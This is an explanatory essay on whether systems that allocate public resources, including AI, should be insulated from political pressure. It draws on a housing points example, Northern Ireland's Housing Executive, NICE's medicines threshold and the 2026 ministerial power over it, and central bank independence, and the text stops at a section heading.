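# Should AI systems that allocate public resources be insulated from political pressure?

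## What insulation from politics means

Governments distribute many scarce resources, including donor organs, expensive medicines, school places, home care, research grants and social housing. An *allocation rule* is the set of criteria and weights that determine who receives such a resource. A committee, a points table or a computer program may apply the rule, and some governments now use artificial intelligence (AI). *Insulation* means legal or technical arrangements that stop politicians or interest groups from changing a decision, or the rule behind it, at will. For example, a statute may forbid ministers to instruct an agency, or software may prevent anyone from reordering a list once the program has produced it.

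People disagree over whether insulation protects the public or leaves decision-makers answerable to nobody. Most of the precedents are expert committees and simple formulas, not modern AI. The question is difficult partly because "political pressure" covers very different kinds of conduct.

### Four pressures on one housing list

Suppose a city has 100 vacant social homes and 1,000 households that want one. A program gives each household a score equal to its need, on a scale from 0 to 100, plus two points for every year on the waiting list. The 100 households with the highest scores get homes. Household A has a need score of 80 and has waited one year, for a total of 82. Household B has a need score of 50 and has waited eight years, for a total of 66.

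The city council then votes, after a public debate, to raise the weight on waiting from two points a year to five. A now scores 85 and B scores 90, so B overtakes A even though neither family's circumstances have changed. The order changed because councillors decided that a long wait should count for more, and residents who disagree know which councillors to vote against.

Suppose a minister telephones the housing director and asks the director to move one family from 400th place on the waiting list into the top 100. There are only 100 homes, so the household that was in 100th place doesn't get one, and it never finds out about the call.

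A campaign funded by an association of former soldiers to get extra points for its members is harder to judge. The association may be right about what its members need, and open lobbying is an ordinary part of democracy, but poorer groups cannot afford a campaign of the same size.

Finally, an official with access to the code makes the program count waiting time from a household's latest renewal instead of its first application. This changes hundreds of scores, but the published rule stays the same, and the official may sincerely regard the edit as a bug fix.

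Protecting the system from all of these influences would block the council's vote as well as the minister's phone call. The vote should require notice, reasons and equal application to everyone, while calls like the minister's should simply be prohibited. The soldiers' association should be free to campaign if it discloses its spending and can win only through a public change to the rule. The city needs access controls and a record of every edit to guard against the official.

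English housing law already makes similar distinctions. MHCLG's *Allocation of accommodation* (2012), the housing ministry's guidance to councils, revised in July 2025, explains that a council must have an allocation scheme and follow it. Before a major change of policy, the council must send the draft to the housing associations it works with for comment. Councillors may not help decide an allocation if the home or the applicant is in their ward. They may still speak for a constituent before the deciding body and vote on general policy, such as giving older people priority for certain types of property. MHCLG suggests vetting and random checks by senior officers to guard against dishonest staff. Former soldiers get extra priority if they have urgent housing needs and fall within one of the statutory categories of need, a preference that anyone can read and argue against.

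### What can be insulated

An allocation system has several layers, and a government can protect one while leaving the others open.

| Layer | In the housing example | Pressure on that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | House those in greatest need first | The council decides to favour local workers instead |
| Weights | Two points for each year of waiting | The council raises the figure to five |
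| Individual decisions | Household A gets a particular flat | A minister asks for a favour |
| Staff and budget | The director, and the assessors who measure need | A mayor replaces the director or halves the number of assessors |
| Code, data and updates | The program, its records and each new version | An official redefines waiting time |

Protecting one part of the allocation process from political pressure may achieve little if another stays exposed. A mayor who cannot change the ranking can still underfund the office that assesses need, and then people who struggle with forms drop off the list even though no one altered a score.

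Governments often buy their software, which creates a further difficulty. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a review centred on American local government, describes how agencies treat such purchases as internal management. Purchasing rules often exempt agencies from the record-keeping and public justification that a policy decision would require, so a vendor's developers can end up making policy. In England, a council may pay a contractor to make individual allocations and even to review them, but it may not contract out adopting or altering the allocation scheme. A vendor's update that changes how the program counts waiting time is hard to classify under this rule, because it may amount to altering the scheme.

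### Independence, override, accountability and contestation

The usual vocabulary for independence comes from central banking. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1994 conference paper, Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds. A bank has *goal independence* when it can choose its ultimate policy goals, such as whether stable prices matter more than stable output. It has *instrument independence* when it can choose the means of pursuing its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, since a contract with the government fixed its goals. A bank ordered to increase the money supply at a given rate would have neither.

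A housing agency has instrument independence if it must serve the neediest first but can design the score that ranks applicants. It also has goal independence if it can decide whether need should come first at all. The score's weights fit badly into this distinction, because "serve the neediest first" does not settle whether a year of waiting is worth two points or five, and whoever chooses the number affects who gets housed. In *Central Bank Independence*, Palley (2019) raises the same objection about monetary policy. He calls it a myth that a government can set a bank's goals and then leave the bank to carry them out neutrally. The objection is at least as strong in housing, where changing a weight moves identifiable families up or down a list.

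An *override* is a decision by an elected or appointed official that replaces either an outcome, as the minister's favour would, or the rule itself, as the council's vote does. Overrides can carry a penalty, as in an economic model Debelle and Fischer mention, where the government may overrule its central bank but suffers a loss if it does. A duty to publish each override of a housing list, with reasons, would work in a similar way.

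*Accountability* is a duty to explain decisions to a body that can ask questions and impose consequences. *Contestation* is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. A housing director who faces the council every month is accountable, but an applicant whose file omits a child's disability may still have no way to fix it. In other cases, reviewers correct individual errors but nobody answers for the weights. In England, a council that rules an applicant ineligible must give its grounds in writing, and the applicant can ask for a review. MHCLG recommends that a more senior officer or a fresh panel carry out the review, and suggests allowing 21 days to request it and eight weeks to answer.

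### Committees, formulas, predictions and language models

Insulation protects different things depending on who or what applies the rule. Homelessness services in the United States have tried four kinds of decision-maker on much the same task.

Caseworkers use judgment, as committees do. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used machine learning to examine their decisions and found them consistent, even where no simple rule could predict their choices. It estimated that caseworkers used their discretion in ways that benefited vulnerable people.

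A fixed formula adds up points from answers to set questions. The best-known in this field is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used. Anyone can recompute a score, but the score does not necessarily decide who gets help. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared scores in St. Louis with the help that households later received. When a household that got intensive housing support was compared with one that did not, the recipient had the higher score about 69% of the time among single adults, 53% among families and 51% among young people. Chance would give 50%. Some of the mismatch reflects which homes happened to be free. Even so, a law protecting the formula in St. Louis would have protected something that often did not determine what help a household got.

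A statistical model uses past records to predict a future event, and choosing which event to predict is a policy decision. Levy and colleagues describe the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that Santa Clara County can house them first. People with high costs may well have high needs. But a young person who costs little now and will suffer for decades ranks low, and women or immigrants may also rank low if they use fewer services for reasons unrelated to need.

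A language model is a program that has learned from large quantities of text to answer questions in ordinary language. It has no explicit table of weights unless its operators supply one. Pokharel and colleagues gave two models real questionnaire answers, asked them to choose between pairs of households, and combined the choices into a ranking, then repeated the procedure on the same data. Agreement between the two rankings from the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each run covered only about 40% of the possible pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from sampling. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

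*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within one run, placing A above B, B above C and C above A, or it can produce a different list each time it runs. A program that listed applicants in random order would never contradict itself within a run, but it would still be useless. Of three small models, one made the fewest circular judgments on all four datasets, and a different one gave the most repeatable rankings on all four. If a system's rankings vary between runs, freezing its code does not settle who gets the home.

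### The case for insulation

Supporters of insulation argue first that the applicants who can reach a minister to ask for an exception are seldom those in greatest need. They add that each exception seems humane to the person granting it, because that person doesn't see the household that loses its place.

Northern Ireland is a stark example from housing. Lord Cameron's report on the unrest of the late 1960s, in a passage that Surf Wiki reproduces, found that some councils had refused or failed to adopt a points system for allocating houses. It also found that in certain cases councils had misused their discretion over houses to keep local government under Unionist control, at the expense of Catholics. A 1971 statute created a single Housing Executive, which took over from 61 local authorities and several other bodies. According to the Northern Ireland Housing Executive's *Housing Executive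 marks 50th Anniversary of formation*, a key purpose was to remove political controversy from housing.

Another argument is consistency, which favours machines in particular. *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a human decision-maker can lie about a motive or fail to notice it. An auditor can rerun a program with one field changed, such as an applicant's ethnicity, and see whether the result differs.

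Insulation can also protect aims that take longer than an election cycle. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, defends insulation as protection against politicians who want to exploit short-term trade-offs between inflation and employment. This defence draws on the theory of *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because it has become hard to break. A household that has turned down a private tenancy because it is near the top of the housing waiting list is relying on such a promise.

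### The case against insulation

Critics reply that an allocation rule is itself a political choice, and that insulating it only preserves the choice of whoever held power at the time. In *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, public administration researcher İbrahim Hatipoğlu argues that algorithms move political choices into thresholds and categories, where citizens encounter them as technical results. Data alone cannot determine how to weigh need against waiting time. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that allocation algorithms across its field make the same mistake by assuming that an optimal solution exists.

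Publishing the formula does not fully answer this. A reader of the CITP post recalled an aunt, a biology professor, who handed over her class's marks and asked for the weights that would give certain students certain grades. Officials can also blame a formula for their own decisions. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm", but Levy and colleagues note that it had done exactly what its designers specified.

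The law professor Michael Livermore makes a different objection in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). A program may not be able to tell corruption, such as an official steering a contract to a relative, from contracts that go to a newly organised community and may help it gain a political voice. Officials also restrain the government above them when they argue, delay or refuse. With an automated system, there is nobody to persuade, and the only remedy is to rewrite the program.

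Supporters' partial answer is that formal rules can sharpen political argument. The economist Diane Coyle (2018) observes that fudges and compromises can disguise trade-offs in politics, whereas algorithms force a decision about which outcomes to maximise. That helps only if somebody with a mandate can then change that decision.

In Northern Ireland, for example, politicians later lost control of individual lettings but kept control of the rule. Hansard (1978) records that the Housing Executive allocated homes under a scheme that a government department had approved. According to CAIN, an online archive on the Northern Ireland conflict, councillors kept an advisory Housing Council, whose recommendations the Executive had to consider. Argument moved almost at once to the weights in the rule. Hansard (1972) records that in June 1972 a minister told the Commons that a points system now decided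 allocations and that he saw no evidence of discrimination. Another member immediately asked him to re-examine the points system.

One of the weights turned out badly. People who faced intimidation could get 200 points, and Inside Housing's *Intimidation points to be removed from housing selection scheme in Northern Ireland* reports that university researchers found the system "much more responsive to threat than need". In January 2025 the communities minister, Gordon Lyons, told the Assembly that he would abolish those points. Applicants who already held them would keep them, according to the BBC's *Intimidation victims will not receive priority housing points*. The episode supports insulating individual decisions but is evidence against locking the weights, since a locked scheme would have kept the distortion.

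### Where the evidence comes from

Scholars have rarely compared allocation across fields. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers, selected from 1,070, on subjects from organ transplantation to disaster relief, and found that researchers in one field had little contact with those in another. The most useful cases differ in who or what applies the rule and in which part of the process politicians can influence. NICE, which decides which medicines the health service in England should fund, works through committees. Central banks don't allocate resources to named people, but the theory of independence developed around them. Kidneys and livers are allocated to patients by formula and statistical score. Pressure from protesters led officials to withdraw algorithms in Boston's schools and in English exam grading.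 American care programmes use software to set hours of help for disabled people, who have had to fight for a way to challenge it. The cases involving modern AI are Albania's public contracts and American federal grants, where the executive itself runs the system.

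## Medicines in England: NICE and ministers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which medicines improve health enough to justify their price to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The government set it up in 1999. Committees make its decisions using an economic model of each medicine, usually a spreadsheet. No AI system decides the outcome. Until 2026 NICE also chose how much the NHS should normally pay for a given improvement in health. Ministers now make that choice, but the committees still decide on individual medicines.

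### From evidence to funding

NICE appraises the medicines that ministers direct it to appraise. It first decides which patients the appraisal covers and which existing treatment to compare the new medicine with. The manufacturer then submits its clinical trial results and a model that projects costs and health over the rest of patients' lives. Trials often last only a few years, so much of the projection rests on assumptions. Academics under contract to NICE look for assumptions that favour the medicine, such as a benefit that continues for years after treatment stops, and rerun the model without them.

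The evidence then goes to a committee of doctors, health economists, lay people and others, none of whom work for NICE. The committee also hears from patients, carers and clinical experts. If it is inclined to reject the medicine, NICE publishes a draft for comment, and the company often responds by offering a lower, confidential price.

The company, and the patient and professional groups that took part, can appeal against the final draft. They must argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence. An appeal panel can send the case back to the committee but cannot itself approve the medicine.

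The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), explains that the NHS in England must by law fund a medicine that NICE recommends in these appraisals, normally within three months. NICE (2025) reported that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or around 70 a year, so refusals are less common than their publicity suggests. Appraisals are slow, and pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* describes a trial of a shorter initial assessment for promising medicines, intended to take six months instead of 12.

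### Working out the cost of a QALY

NICE measures health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. The values for states of health below full health come from surveys of the public about how good or bad each state would be.

Suppose that patients on the current treatment live for two years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 1.2 QALYs. A new drug gives them two and a half years at a quality of 0.8, or 2.0 QALYs, so the gain is 0.8. Treating a patient with the new drug costs £25,600 more than current care. Leaving aside the discount that NICE applies to costs and benefits in later years, the cost of each extra QALY is:

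£25,600 ÷ 0.8 = £32,000

The committee compares this figure with the *cost-effectiveness threshold*, the most the health service will normally pay for one extra QALY. From 2004 until early 2026, the threshold was a range of £20,000 to £30,000. Committees normally accepted medicines below £20,000. Within the range, they considered how certain the estimate was and whether the QALY figure had missed some benefit. Above £30,000, they needed increasingly strong reasons to accept a medicine, so they would normally have rejected this drug at £32,000. The drug falls within the new range of £25,000 to £35,000, but a committee could still reject it if it distrusted the model.

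The threshold also affects prices. Under the old upper limit, a drug that added 0.8 QALYs could cost at most £24,000 more than current care, so the company could have brought its drug within the range by cutting the price by £1,600 per patient. Under the new limit, the drug can cost up to £28,000 more. The higher range therefore admits some medicines that committees would have refused, and lets companies charge more for medicines that would have passed anyway.

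### What the same money would do elsewhere

The NHS budget does not grow when NICE recommends a medicine, so the money has to come from other care. The *opportunity cost* is what that money would have achieved in its best other use. Claxton, Martin, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*, tried to measure what the NHS gives up in practice. They compared local health bodies that spent different amounts on diseases such as cancer and heart disease, and estimated how many deaths the extra spending prevented. Places with sicker populations tend to spend more, which can make spending look ineffective, so the researchers used statistical methods to separate the effects of money and need. They then converted deaths into QALYs. Their central estimate was that each extra £12,936 of NHS spending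 produced one more QALY.

On that estimate, other patients lose about 2 QALYs when £25,600 is taken from other services. The drug gives its recipient 0.8, so the population has a net loss of about 1.2 QALYs for each patient treated. Nobody can identify the patients who lose out, because the losses are spread across longer waits, reduced nursing cover and appointments that never happen.

Economists dispute the figure. Barnsley, Towse, Karlsberg Schaffer and Sussex (2013) published a *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, the working paper that contained the first version of the estimate. They worked at the Office of Health Economics, a research body founded by the drug industry's trade association. They objected, among other things, that the study could link spending to deaths in only some areas of medicine and had to extrapolate to the rest. The study also assumed that money improves quality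 of life roughly in proportion to its effect on mortality. That is a large assumption for mental health care or hip replacements, which mostly improve people's lives rather than extend them. Claxton and colleagues put the chance that the true figure was below £30,000 at 97%, but this accounts for statistical uncertainty and not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

*Estimating the Marginal Productivity of the English National Health Service from 2003 to 2012* (Lomas, Martin and Claxton, 2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, puts the cost of a QALY at between £5,000 and £15,000. The health department has used £15,000 when assessing the effects of its policies. At any of these figures, paying for the drug in the example reduces the population's health, because it would avoid doing so only if a QALY cost more than £32,000 elsewhere in the NHS, about two and a half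 times Claxton's estimate.

NICE's independence did not prevent such losses. *Population-Health Impact of New Drugs Recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England During 2000–20* (Naci, Murphy, Woods and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the drugs NICE had recommended produced 3.75 million QALYs at a cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 5 million QALYs in existing services. That comparison depends on the £15,000 figure, which is disputed. But if the figure is roughly right, an insulated body kept a harmful cost-effectiveness threshold in place for two decades, much as Northern Ireland's housing scheme kept its intimidation points.

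NICE had not derived its range from evidence about opportunity cost either. According to the department's impact assessment, NICE had no explicit threshold when it began, and the range it adopted in 2004 reflected the pattern of its committees' past decisions. The department calls the range a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

### How NICE answered for its decisions

NICE's leaders could not claim to have found the one correct way to ration, so they defended its choices with a theory that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set out in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). Daniels and Sabin observed that reasonable people disagree about rationing, with some giving priority to the sickest and others to those who would benefit most. Since no principle has general agreement, they asked what process would make a decision acceptable to people who disagree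 with it.

Their answer, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*, has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish both their decisions and their reasons. People looking for fair terms of cooperation must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. There must be a way to challenge decisions and revise them when new evidence or arguments appear. Finally, somebody must enforce the other three conditions. NICE adopted this approach in *Social Value Judgements*, its statement of the principles behind its guidance.

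NICE comes close to meeting the first condition, since it publishes long explanations of what its committees believed and why. However, the confidential discounts often prevent outsiders from working out the final cost per QALY. The requirement for relevant reasons is less useful for choosing a threshold, because fair-minded people can agree that cost is relevant without knowing whether the limit should be £13,000 or £30,000.

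NICE created a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on questions of value. NICE recruited 30 members of the public to reflect the population, excluding people who worked for the NHS or the drug industry. They met for a few days at a time, heard witnesses and reported on questions such as whether a patient's age should count. The council never ruled on a medicine. NICE chose the council's questions and had no duty to follow its answers.

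The courts had more power. LaingBuisson News' *High Court showdown for NICE decision* reported that a dispute over dementia drugs had led to the first *judicial review* of NICE, in which a court would examine whether NICE had acted lawfully. The drug company Eisai brought the case after NICE restricted its Alzheimer's drug, donepezil, to patients with moderate disease. NICE had given Eisai a read-only spreadsheet of the economic model, so the company could not change an assumption and run the model again.

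In May 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release a working version of its model, because a company could not properly challenge a calculation it was unable to test. The judges did not decide whether the model was wrong or whether donepezil was worth its price. In 2011, after a fresh review of the evidence, NICE extended the drug to people with mild disease. The ruling did not produce that result by itself, but it made access to the model a legal requirement, which NICE had treated as a matter for its own discretion.

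Courts have been more reluctant to interfere with technical judgment. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal upholds regulatory judgment in technical field* (2020) describes the case of a patient with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, who wanted the drug Kuvan. NICE had sent it through its ordinary programme, where the limit was £30,000 per QALY, rather than its programme for very rare conditions, where it could recommend drugs costing up to £100,000 per QALY, so the choice of route could decide the outcome before any committee met. The court upheld NICE's decision.

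Individual patients cannot use NICE's own appeal process. The process also has a built-in bias towards funding medicines, because companies and patient groups appeal when they want a medicine funded, but hardly anyone appeals on behalf of the unidentified patients who will get less care to fund it.

### Two concessions on cancer drugs

Politicians found ways around the threshold long before they controlled it. In 2008 NICE provoked a public outcry by provisionally rejecting several drugs for advanced kidney cancer. Mike Richards, the government's national cancer director, was then reviewing access to medicines for the health secretary. His report, *Improving Access to Medicines for NHS Patients* (2008), called for urgent work to make more drugs available near the end of life, even if they failed the usual test of cost-effectiveness.

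NICE responded in January 2009 with special rules for treatments that extended life by at least three months in small groups of patients who would normally live less than 24 months. A committee could give extra weight to the QALYs these patients gained, which in practice raised the limit to about £50,000 per QALY. The drug in the earlier example could then have cost £40,000 more than current care, instead of £24,000. NICE issued the rules itself under heavy political pressure, but ministers did not formally override it.

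The public probably did not want this priority. Linley and Hughes (2013), in *Societal Views on NICE, Cancer Drugs Fund and Value-Based Pricing Criteria for Prioritising Medicines*, surveyed 4,118 adults in Great Britain and found support for giving priority to severe diseases, but not for a premium on end-of-life treatment or for special cancer funding. A well-organised campaign for identifiable patients had moved the rule further than the public would have. In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rules with extra weight for severe conditions, whether or not the patient is close to death.

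Ministers did override NICE through the Cancer Drugs Fund. The Conservative Party promised the fund before the 2010 election, and the coalition government set aside money for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised. The fund spent £1.27 billion between 2010 and 2016. In its *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that officials lacked the data to judge what the fund had done for patients.

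*Do Patient Access Schemes for High-Cost Cancer Drugs Deliver Value to Society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2017) examined the clinical trial evidence for 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. Trials had shown a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Some of the other drugs may have slowed the disease or eased symptoms, and a trial can miss a real effect. Still, on Claxton's estimate, £1.27 billion would have bought nearly 100,000 QALYs in other services, and it is hard to find a benefit close to that in the trial results.

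The fund did, however, have some merits as an exercise of political power. Voters had heard the promise before an election. NICE's negative verdicts stayed on the public record, and a separate budget showed the cost of overriding them. In 2016 the government and NHS England redesigned the fund. It now pays for promising drugs for a limited time while researchers collect better evidence, and then NICE decides.

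### A trade deal and a new power

On 1 December 2025 the British and American governments announced a deal on medicines. American tariffs on British medicines would stay at zero, and in return, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, Britain agreed to raise the net prices it pays for new medicines by 25%. The higher NICE threshold was part of that commitment. It raises the bottom of the range by 25%, from £20,000 to £25,000, and the top by about 17%. Britain also agreed to raise spending on new medicines to 0.6% of national income within ten years, roughly double the share at the time.

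Ministers had no legal power to introduce the threshold they had agreed. Only NICE's board could change it, and the board had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. On 9 December the Department of Health and Social Care proposed giving the health secretary power to direct NICE on the threshold. *Changes to NICE regulations*, the department's consultation document, argued that the threshold should also take account of industrial policy, growth and investment, which were matters for an elected government. The department also proposed removing NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from such a direction.

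The public had five weeks to respond. The new range was already government policy by then, so people could comment on the power but had little chance of changing the range. The Department of Health and Social Care received 203 complete responses, which it breaks down in the government's reply, *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026).

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the power to the standard threshold | 24% | 57% |
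| Apply it to all NICE guidance on health spending | 34% | 53% |
| Free NICE from the duty to consult on resulting changes | 14% | 76% |

The disagreement in the first row came from people with opposing views. Many wanted ministers to have no such power at all, and 40% of the written answers raised political interference. But 62% of the business respondents also disagreed, and supporters of a wider power wanted ministers to direct other parts of NICE's method too. One suggestion was to reduce the rate at which NICE discounts future benefits, which would favour treatments whose benefits come later. On the second question, 89% of businesses agreed. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion, but among those who replied, the companies selling medicines were much keener on ministerial control than individuals were.

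Respondents in every group opposed dropping the duty to consult, including 60 of the 76 organisations. The department replied that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the government. NICE could still consult on how to implement a direction, and had begun doing so in January. Ministers would engage with interested parties "as appropriate" before using the power again. The department concluded that none of the concerns justified a material change to its proposals.

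### What ministers can now decide

The new power lets ministers raise or lower the threshold in NICE's appraisals of medicines and other technologies, including its programme for very rare diseases. Pharmacy Business reported that the legislation lets ministers overrule NICE, but they can do so only on the threshold. NICE keeps control of its other methods, such as how it judges evidence and models costs. Its committees still decide on each product, and the law still forbids ministers to direct the substance of NICE's guidance, so a health secretary cannot order NICE to approve a particular drug.

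The rule and the outcome are not fully separate, because changing the threshold can change the decision on a particular drug. When a committee has already estimated a drug's cost at £32,000 per QALY, anyone can see that raising the limit from £30,000 to £35,000 may let it through. After the announcement, NICE said it would pause any appraisal in which a drug had failed under the old range but might pass under the new one. The change affected particular medicines whose makers already knew what was at stake. If ministers adjust the threshold often, companies with products just above it will have good reason to lobby for the next adjustment.

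The department expects changes to be "very infrequent", but its proposals do not limit how often ministers can use the power. In its impact assessment, the department concedes that companies may find Britain less predictable as a result. This is a mild form of time inconsistency, in which a government later has reason to abandon a policy it announced.

Ministers can also influence NICE by less formal means. On 8 July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals*, which it had agreed with NICE to clarify how NICE's work should support growth. The goals are weaker than a legal direction and do not specify any drug. But they extend the purpose that justified the new threshold, economic growth, to NICE's wider work, although ministers had promised to leave NICE otherwise independent.

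### Patients who gain and patients who lose

NICE expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines, or new uses of existing ones, each year. One prominent case is Enhertu, which treats a type of advanced breast cancer. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) attributes Enhertu's approval in September 2026 to both the higher threshold and a new deal with its makers. How much each contributed is unclear because the discount in the deal is confidential.

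Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports early figures that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry published on 19 November. If all 15,000 resembled the patient in the earlier example, they would gain 12,000 QALYs at an extra cost of £384 million. On Claxton's estimate, the same money would produce about 29,700 QALYs in other services. The real patients will differ from the example, but a count of those who benefit cannot show a net benefit without subtracting what other patients lose.

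Critics have made that subtraction. Nick Dearden, director of the campaign group Global Justice Now, put the deal's cost at £64 billion by 2036 in the New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026). The same article cites Claxton's prediction that by 2033 the deal will have caused more excess deaths than Covid. These estimates cover the whole deal, including the promised growth in spending on medicines, not just the threshold. They also assume that the NHS receives no new money to pay for it. There would be fewer deaths if a later government missed the spending target or added to the budget.

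A more cautious estimate supports the same conclusion. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, has said that spending on new branded medicines gives the population only half the health benefit of extending existing services. That would be the case if a QALY costs about £30,000 from new medicines and £15,000 elsewhere. The government has put the cost of the deal at about £1 billion over the current Spending Review period. This is consistent with the £64 billion figure because the period covers only the deal's first few years, and most of the promised increase comes later.

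The impact assessment for the new regulations gave no costs, on the grounds that only using the power would create any. When ministers did use the power, they refused to publish the government's assessment of the deal, though it could help to settle the matter. They argued that disclosure could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate.

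### Parliament and the courts

The government made the change through regulations, which ministers write under powers an earlier act gives them. It laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 March 2026 under the *negative procedure*. Such regulations become law once a minister signs them and stay in force unless either House votes to annul them within a set period, usually 40 days.

In February, a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told an MP that a House of Lords committee would scrutinise the merits of the policy (Parallel Parliament, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, 2026). That committee, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, considered the regulations on 17 March. It warned that the government's explanatory material was inadequate because it did not make clear what the policy was meant to achieve or how ministers would carry it out.

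The *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* took effect on 24 March (UK Parliament, 2026). Members of both Houses tabled motions against them in April, but the period for objections ended on 27 April and the motions lapsed on 29 April, when the parliamentary session closed. Neither House had voted to annul the regulations, and NICE was already using the new range.

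A second committee, which checks the legal quality of regulations, not their merits, also raised a concern. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* lists the NICE regulations as an "unexpected use of enabling power". The committee examined 1,324 instruments in that session and reported only four for unusual or unexpected use of a power. Critics can fairly cite this as a sign that Parliament had not intended the 2012 act to be used this way. But the committee has a separate category for doubt about whether a legal power exists at all, and the NICE regulations were not among the 21 instruments it reported on that ground.

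Global Justice Now and Just Treatment, a patients' organisation, have gone to the High Court, arguing that ministers used regulations to alter what Parliament had intended in the act that set out NICE's functions and independence. Their lawyers wrote to the department in May 2026 to demand that it revoke the regulations, and the government defended its position in reply. In the latest update on its case page, *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026), Just Treatment announced on 3 June that the claimants had filed their case and were waiting to hear whether the court would allow a full judicial review. Judges turn away claims at this stage if they consider them too weak to argue. If the claimants win, the court will have decided that ministers needed a clearer mandate from Parliament, without deciding what the NHS should pay for a QALY.

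### Spending levels or a power grab?

NICE has defended the transfer of its power. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that in a health service funded by general taxation, government should decide the level of health spending. NICE repeated the argument in its annual report and called the thresholds "the manifestation of that choice".

The principle is sound, but it does not quite fit this case. Governments already decide how much to spend on health when they set the NHS budget. The threshold determines how that budget is split between new medicines and everything else. Raising it would have been a decision to spend more on health if the Treasury had paid the extra cost. According to Dearden, the Treasury provided no new funding, so the money must come from other patients' care.

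The department's own argument is better. If the NHS's only purpose were to produce as much health as possible from its budget, the right threshold could be found by measurement, and ministers would have no special authority over it. But this government also wants investment and access to the American market, and someone has to decide how much health to give up for them. An appointed board with legal duties confined to health and social care has no mandate to make that decision. In the terms used for central banks, ministers have claimed goal independence for themselves and left NICE most of its instrument independence. NICE's record also weakens the case for leaving the threshold alone, since the board chose it with little evidence and kept it for more than 20 years.

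The charge of a power grab is therefore a weak objection to elected politicians setting the threshold, but a much stronger one to how they did it. In August 2025 a minister told Parliament that the price of NHS medicines would "never be on the table" in a trade agreement. The government agreed the new range before it asked anyone about the power to impose it. Dearden writes that it released the text of the deal on the Thursday night before Easter, more than a week after the regulations took effect. The estimate of what other patients will lose remains secret.

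Under Daniels and Sabin's standard, access to a foreign market could count as a relevant reason for paying more for medicines, at least if patients could see what they were giving up. The government has not let them see this, but it could do so without returning control of the threshold to NICE. It could publish the expected loss of health with each direction and ask Parliament to vote on the direction.

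## Interest rates: independent central banks

While British ministers were taking control of the medicines threshold, an American president was trying to dismiss a member of the board that helps to set interest rates. Most rich democracies limit politicians' influence over those rates. A central bank's committee usually votes on the rate, and a higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and eventually inflation. Central banks don't leave the choice to an AI system or a fixed formula, and they don't decide who gets a kidney or a home. Economists developed their most exact argument for insulation while studying central banks, but much of it does not apply to allocating scarce resources.

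### Promises that governments have reason to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make a sensible choice at every step and still end up worse off than if it had committed to a rule at the start. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer nobody to live there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the sensible choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

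Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best today stops being best once other people have acted on it. The background paper to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize in economics gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples.

Signing a wage agreement is the equivalent, in monetary policy, of building the houses. Workers and employers fix wages for a year or more based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises for a while. A government that sincerely promised stable prices therefore has a reason to break its promise once wages are fixed. Workers know this, so they ask for higher wages from the start.

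### Two per cent inflation for nothing

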